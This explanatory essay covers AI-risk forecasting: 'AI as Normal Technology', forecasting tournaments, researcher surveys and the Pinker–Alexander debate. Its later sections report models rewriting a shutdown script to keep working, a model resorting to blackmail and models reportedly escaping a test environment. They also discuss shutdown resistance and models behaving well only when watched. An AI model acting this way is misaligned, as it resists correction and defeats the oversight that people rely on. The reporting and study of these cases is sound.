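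Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a prediction that already looks doubtful. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* Mathematics is easier to check than most science, so AI was likely to succeed there first, but neither group seems to have expected it so soon.

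### Objections to the essay

Unlike electricity, AI may be able to speed up its own adoption and improvement. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything humans do, including managing other AIs. If it can, new companies could use AI for most of their work from the start, without waiting for old companies to change their habits.

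Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Better software can't remove the need for clinical trials, which often take 10–15 years. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure every disease, but clinical trials would not delay a catastrophe caused by AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

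In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors graded the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats.

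The result suggests that engineering skill is not enough for AI to take over research, and a second model failed in much the same way. But the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the study is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about the next few years.

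Another objection is that AI, like electricity, could do serious harm long before it spreads widely. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the essay's argument about jobs but not about safety. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. So the slow spread of AI, the best-supported part of their theory, offers little reassurance about catastrophe.

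Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That is hard to reconcile with their agreement in the joint statement that rapid, secret improvement of AI could be catastrophic, since this could happen inside a company before the public had used the system. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis. This is a large gap, given Buterin's concern about armed forces.

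Critics also complain that "normal" can be stretched to cover almost anything. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Prospect describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity. A legal scholar writing for the review site Jotwell admired the phrase but predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Some critics of the industry also dislike the phrase. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, titled a November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

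The guide to "AI as Normal Technology" calls its thesis "almost tautological" and says that human choices could still lead to radically different futures, including the one in "AI 2027". This makes it easier to complain that the thesis can't be tested. If slow change confirms the theory, and fast change only shows that people made bad choices, nothing could refute it. However, the forecast that AI's economic effects will take decades could clearly turn out to be wrong.

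### The evidence from 2026

In 2026 AI became much better at paid work, but the economy changed little. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

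AI's ability to do paid work has grown far faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score 13 months earlier.

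Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss this as easily as a bar exam score, because people had paid for the projects. But in a freelance project, the client has already decided what to make and will check the result. In his keynote, Narayanan said writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. AI has not reduced the rest, which includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the product. If a company used AI for work like the index's projects, most of the results would also fall short, and the company might not know in advance which ones.

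Narayanan illustrates this problem with an agent that has a 70% success rate. A company can assign it only the tasks it does well if those are always the same 70%, but if it fails unpredictably at 30% of everything, someone has to check all its work. He and his colleagues tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain how AI can improve quickly without raising profits much.

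The 2026 figures fit the essay well, because it allowed for rapid progress in the laboratory and predicted slow change elsewhere. They are evidence against the view that AI would have transformed the economy by now. But they are only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over that of "AI 2027", which also expected AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrived. Slow productivity growth is also a poor guide to what comes next, as the experience of American factories in the 1920s showed.

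### Whether the authors have changed their minds

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because the view had never depended on AI progress stalling. They had said little about self-improving AI because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still hold the main position of "AI as Normal Technology" but now attach a clearer condition to it. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". He argues that self-improvement would not automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, since each has its own obstacles. He agrees that AGI already exists in one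 sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without getting any better, but only after a couple of decades of work on reliability, regulation and much else.

On 10 November 2026 the two authors and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* says they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to still set the pace of change. To their credit, the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, the development most likely to prove them wrong.

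### What would count against them

The joint statement contains the clearest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They say that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Unfortunately, by the time such systems were in use, governments might have lost the chance to choose a different policy.

Some earlier signs are worth watching for. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and the meaning of "fairly general-purpose" is open to dispute. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built a simple iPhone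 app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The result is impressive, but it covers only one task.

A better early test is how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks, which "AI as Normal Technology" called a key measure to track. In 2025 the essay reported no examples of rapid adoption for such tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. Its prediction of slow change would be wrong, even without strong AGI, if within two or three years most hospitals let AI choose treatments without a doctor's review, or most banks let it approve large loans unsupervised.

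Their claim about control needs a separate test, because AI could spread slowly and still be dangerous. In their guide, they say that controlling AI without solving alignment does not seem "particularly hard". The strongest evidence against this would be AI systems repeatedly getting past access limits and monitoring that competent operators had set up.

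## The forecasters who could not agree

The "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" camps listed points they agreed on, but they did not try to settle on a probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, had tried to do so in 2022. It recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they spent months forecasting the worst things that could happen to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

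Scott Alexander reported in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the experts' and superforecasters' estimates mostly didn't converge. The hope was that they would, with the experts supplying knowledge and the superforecasters supplying skill at turning it into probabilities.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the institute combined the two groups into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

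No one could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute paid forecasters for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. For more distant questions, it rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers. It also offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

These were the median estimates for AI at the end:

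| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' estimate, which skeptics often quote, is not negligible, since it is about 38,000 times Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million. If delaying AI by a year would lead to 3 million deaths, as in the earlier calculation, then even on the superforecasters' estimate the delay would break even by removing about a tenth of the extinction risk.

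Months of argument barely moved either group, partly because the participants had dozens of questions to answer and AI was only one of the subjects. Peter McCluskey, an investor who took part, wrote afterwards that the discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

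Neither group had a compelling reason to defer to the other. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as accurate "over short time horizons", and nobody has a record of accuracy about the year 2100. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers and to enter a tournament about extinction. A superforecaster could reasonably suspect that the experts' average risk estimate was too high before reading their arguments.

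The tournament also closed at an unlucky time, on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few hours with a good chatbot might have done more to persuade the superforecasters than months of argument, and the institute's next study offers some evidence on this.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members worry about AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of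 the study.

This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants read background material and each other's arguments, and discussed them online. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. For each crux, they estimated how likely each answer was by 2030 and how they would judge the risk if that answer proved correct.

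The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. After eight weeks on this one subject, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Hype, ignorance and a crowded timetable can't explain much of that gap, since the skeptics had read the arguments and seen GPT-4.

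The two groups had broadly similar expectations for the next few years, so those expectations explained little of their disagreement. The question that best accounted for it was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap. Both groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at most tasks by 2100, putting the chance at around 90%.

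They disagreed more about what would happen after that, including how quickly AI would go on improving, whether it would develop harmful goals and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different views of how the world works. The skeptics thought that large changes usually take longer than people expect and that anyone who predicts the end of humanity needs very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that building something more capable than humans was plainly dangerous, so anyone who called it safe should have to show why. Arguing about next year's models does little to settle which starting point is better.

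The groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. When the institute asked about the chance of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in the next 1,000 years, the skeptics said about 30% and the worried group about 40%. Many of the skeptics were evidently not optimists about AI, since they thought things might go very badly, though not within a lifetime.

The study was small, and the institute had chosen participants because they disagreed, so the figures can't show how common either view is. A survey of thousands of researchers is a better way to measure that.

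### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers for the research project AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest, from 2023. Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. More than two-thirds thought AI surpassing humans was more likely to turn out well than badly. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

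The survey used three versions of the main question, and each respondent saw one at random. In the most general version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version that added "within the next 100 years", and 10% for one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

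That last result is inconsistent with the others, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves. The wording probably brought a particular scenario to mind and made it seem more likely. Wording had an even larger effect when Grace and her colleagues asked about work. The median researcher expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

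Wording can also affect estimates of very small probabilities. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace discusses an experiment from the institute's tournament report. Respondents gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower when researchers mentioned that a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". People who rarely think about probabilities may therefore write "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely". Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. This is a good answer, but the lightning experiment is still a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

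The most common complaint is about who replies. Only 15% of the people invited took part in 2023, and if those who were worried replied more often, the median estimate of the risk would be too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also noted the survey's links with effective altruism and reported critics' concern that speculation about the future distracts from harm that AI is doing now.

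Grace has better evidence than most survey researchers against the objection that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to want an alarming result. The 85% who did not reply may still think differently, but fear of AI among those who did is unlikely to be the main explanation for the result.

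For comparison, a survey with strong self-selection looks very different. The organisers of a debate on AI risk at Harvard put almost the same question to their audience, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before anyone had spoken, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, against 16.2% for Grace's researchers. (The researchers' mean is much higher than their median because some of them gave very high answers.)

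A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment. Two of its three versions set no deadline, whereas the tournament asked about extinction by 2100. Some of the gap between the researchers and the superforecasters therefore comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement.

Researchers may think a catastrophe is possible without worrying about it much. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 of them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk was not their main worry. Grace puts the response rate at only 4%, but the result is plausible. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already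 here. Skeptics who cite the survey are right that extinction is not the field's main worry, but this does not mean the field thinks extinction is nearly impossible.

Opinion may have hardened since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at only 5% can still want that, because the possible loss is so large.

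### Whether the skeptics have read the arguments

People who worry about AI often suspect that the experts who disagree with them have never heard the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to test this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The experts fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The argument that AI would resist correction depends on instrumental convergence, a concept only 21% of the experts had heard of. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

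This is a fair point against experts who dismiss the argument without knowing it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could come before the reading. The 11 skeptics in the study did the reading and changed their estimates by 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that reading has a limited effect. In Grace's 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If ignorance were the main reason for skepticism, the difference should have been larger.

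### Who has been right so far

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups came out about equal overall. They were not equal on AI, where both expected too little and the superforecasters missed by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

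| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look better here, but only by comparison. They would have bet against all four results.

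Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, many from a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

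Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most other forecasts. By September 2026 it had solved 94%. In Grace's survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

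*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts on the institute's 2025 panel disagreed widely about how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower, a split that a median alone would not show.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he lists his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Other scorers have found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at forecasts made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were close on some other tests too, but 20 percentage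 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking. People who follow AI closely can apparently predict a year ahead fairly well, at least when the trend holds.

However, both groups in the tournament overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable energy and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the economy would change much more slowly than the technology.

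### What one result should do to an estimate

The experts did better on AI progress, and a small calculation gives an idea of how much that should increase people's trust in their forecasts about extinction.

Take someone who trusts both groups in the tournament equally. Their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is halfway between 0.38% and 3%, which is 1.69%. Then AI reaches a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, says to multiply the trust in each group by the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescale so that the two shares add up to 100%:

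- Trust in the experts: 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3) = 79%
- Trust in the superforecasters: 2.3 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3) = 21%
- New estimate: 0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% = 2.45%

One surprising result therefore raises the estimate by nearly half. The four results in the table are not independent, because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. Treating them as independent would raise trust in the experts to more than 98% and the estimate to 2.96%. However many benchmarks AI systems beat, this method can never raise the estimate above 3%, the experts' own estimate.

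The choice of experts affects the estimate more than the update does. If the two groups had been those in the 2023 study, whose forecasts were 0.12% and 20%, the estimate would have started at about 10%, and the same shift in trust would have raised it to about 16%.

The calculation also assumes that a group that is better at predicting mathematics scores is just as likely to be better at predicting extinction, which is doubtful. If there is only an even chance that the skill carries over, the new estimate is about 2.1%, hardly different from 1.69% given how rough these numbers are. Among individual forecasters, the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks.

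One reason is that the argument for catastrophe has several steps, and progress on benchmarks is mainly evidence for the first, that AI will become very capable. The skeptics in the 2023 study already put the chance of very capable AI at about 90%. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their doubts are about the later steps, and a chatbot's ability to prove theorems doesn't show whether it would resist being switched off or whether people could stop it.

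Faster progress still matters because it leaves less time to make AI safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on the institute's panel put the odds of a catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel, defines "rapid" as AI that by 2030 can outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks, and "slow" as AI that is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming the world. Someone who has moved from expecting slow progress to rapid progress since 2022 has good reason to raise their estimate. But five times the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3% and far below the worried group's 20%.

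The superforecasters' misses could also point to a fault in how they think. They tend to start from how often something has happened before and expect the future to resemble the past. This habit made them good at predicting elections and wars, but it probably also made them too slow to expect progress in AI. It may also explain much of why their estimate of extinction is low, since humans have never gone extinct. If so, their record on AI should count against that estimate somewhat more than the calculation allows for. But most predictions of unprecedented disaster fail, and the same habit would have served them well in those cases.

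Some other forecasters' estimates have shifted. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated). That matches the estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament rather than that of the superforecasters. But Metaculus users choose themselves, unlike the tournament's participants, and as in the tournament, nobody can pay them for being right about extinction.

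Questions about the later steps in the argument would provide better evidence. One crux for the two groups in the 2023 study was whether testers would find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would find a clear yes much harder to dismiss than another mathematics score, although by their own estimates it would still leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

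## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In the 2023 study, skeptics and worried experts expected much the same progress in AI but disagreed enormously about the danger. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had a similar argument in public in the autumn of 2026. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is best known outside his field for books arguing that human life has become safer and better. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write "AI 2027". He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, while Pinker thinks most scenarios in which it does are preposterous.

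### From a challenge to an essay

The two had long read each other. In the short post *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced* (2021), Pinker ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media. In a remark quoted on the page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander told people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was irrelevant, and that they should treat him as a "black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and judge the ideas.

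By 2026 Alexander was less detached. On 20 September he complained on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He compared the challenge to a duel and said that formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He saw more value in bets on verifiable predictions. He apologised for any offence and denied attacking Alexander personally, but stood by the word "preposterous".

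Alexander answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He had wanted one anyway, because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and would have enjoyed reading it back to him on stage.

Pinker's next contribution, on 23 November, was *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens by quoting the passage of "AI 2027" in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker then remarks that 2027, which the authors considered the most likely year when they published, is about six weeks away. This is a little misleading, because 2027 was their date for the arrival of very capable AI. The killing in the quoted passage happens in mid-2030.

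On 27 November Pinker discussed the subject on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The same day Hollis Robbins published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that judges the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. The fictional Rand scores it two and a half points to one for Pinker and tells both men they have wasted their readers' time.

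### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker begins his letter by arguing that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an AI that knows everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

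Animal behavior gives this view some support. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Hardly any human could do this, but nobody concludes that the bird is more intelligent than a human.

Alexander replies that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will pass humans. He adds that Pinker has doubted this kind of progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both joined an online debate about errors that Gary Marcus had found in early language models. The models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could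 do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

Pinker's record is a good reason to discount his forecasts of what AI won't be able to do. But one of the remarks Alexander quotes against him, from 2023, is "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which is a weaker claim than saying AI would stop improving. Pinker could also be right that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills even if he is wrong about next year's models.

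Steady improvement doesn't guarantee that AI will overtake people at everything. If a score rises by 10 points, then by 5, then by 2.5 and so on, each generation beats the last but the total gain never reaches 20. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. He says nobody has a compelling reason to think it will level off just below human ability, and in mathematics it clearly hasn't.

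He also argues that a single scale is less absurd than Pinker suggests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each skill.

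The comparison between AI generations is weaker evidence for a general factor than it looks. Newer models had more data and computing power, and many separate things can improve together over time. A child's height and vocabulary both grow between ages 5 and 15, but they don't reflect a single ability. However, instead of *g*, Alexander needs only the much weaker claim that developers can improve many skills by the same methods, as they have done for years.

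Pinker had discussed *g* before, in an email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. If that is right, a mind twice as capable as a human might achieve only slightly more, because time, materials and luck would also limit it. This fits Pinker's point about observation, which is the strongest part of his argument. Even a superintelligence would have to test a new drug to learn whether it works. Tests take time and can attract attention, which is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI goes from a laboratory computer to ruling the world in a few days.

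It is a weaker reason to doubt a slower catastrophe. Companies already want AI to run experiments, and an AI could also learn from the enormous number of published results. Alexander's argument also doesn't require an AI that knows everything. European empires conquered much of the world with a very poor understanding of medicine. To cause a catastrophe, AI would have to be better than people at the skills that bring power, but it could be very bad at others, such as finding buried seeds.

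### "No drive to dominate"

Pinker's best-known argument is that being intelligent does not make something want power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he accused people who fear AI of confusing intelligence with motivation. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers design AI, so it need not have the same desire. He added, half joking, that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

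Such jokes may partly explain why Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI only because they are male, a charge Pinker rejects. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander had answered a similar argument, that people in technology imagine a ruthless AI in their own image. He said anyone can find such resemblances, and one could use the same method to dismiss black holes as the invention of superstar physicists who suck up all the funding at their universities.

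Yann LeCun agrees with Pinker about motivation. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct that would make it want to dominate others. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other.

This convincingly answers films in which robots crave power. Nick Bostrom would agree with much of it, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But the argument for catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals, without wanting it for its own sake.

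LeCun debated this with Stuart Russell on Facebook in October 2019. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off on the way. If the robot can disable that person, it will, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun had three answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
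- A competent designer would also be able to add new safeguards when the machine did something unexpected.

A small calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them, so it disables them to gain 0.01. If the designer now subtracts 0.05 points for touching the person, the robot will no longer disable them. LeCun is right that the fix is easy in this case. But the robot could also lock the door or talk the person into going for a walk. If the designer did not think of these options, they carry no penalty and the robot still gains 0.01 by using them.

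Russell's own solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone tried to switch it off, it would treat the attempt as a sign that it was about to do something wrong, and so would have a reason to allow the shutdown.

Pinker and Alexander were both discussing machines whose goals a designer writes down, whereas today's language models learn their goals in training. A developer can penalize a model during training for breaking a rule, but cannot simply inspect the finished model to see whether it learned to follow the rule in general or only when it predicts that someone will check.

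Pinker's point about evolution also fits language models less well than the AI of 2018. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about ambition, revenge and survival. They could imitate a drive they never evolved, and Anthropic's explanation of why its models resorted to blackmail suggests that something like this can happen.

Dogs are a better comparison for skeptics. Breeders turned wolves into animals that are mostly friendly to people, so human selection can remove aggression as well as create it. Training an AI is closer to breeding than to natural selection. But dogs still bite sometimes, and breeders had thousands of years to work and could easily overpower a vicious dog.

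### What tests of AI models add

Russell's coffee robot shows that a machine could resist people without any drive to dominate them. Turning this into a forecast would require evidence that real AI systems pursue goals persistently and get around people who are in the way. It would also require evidence that more capable systems would go as far as seizing control, and that people couldn't stop them. Tests have provided some evidence about persistence and getting around people, but very little about whether systems would seize control or whether people could stop them.

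In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. Some OpenAI models rewrote the script and kept working, occasionally even when they had been told to allow the shutdown.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind then suggested that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models they tested complied. Palisade later reported that some models kept interfering with the shutdown even when given clearer instructions.

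This supports Pinker and LeCun more than the first headlines suggested, since a simple safeguard, a clearer instruction, often worked. But Russell's argument applies even if a model has no fear of death. A model that disables a shutdown script because it still has maths problems to finish is behaving much like the coffee robot.

The incidents of 2026 add evidence from outside staged tests of this kind. Fortune (2026), for example, mentions two OpenAI models that reportedly escaped the company's closed test environment. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked in AI for decades, discussed the year's rogue agents with Claire Lehmann and still thinks the doomers are wrong (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann, 2026). That view is reasonable, because a system that breaks out to finish a task has shown that it will get around an obstacle, which is far from trying to rule anyone. But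 before these incidents, a skeptic could have said that AI would not get around obstacles in the real world at all.

### The paperclip maximiser

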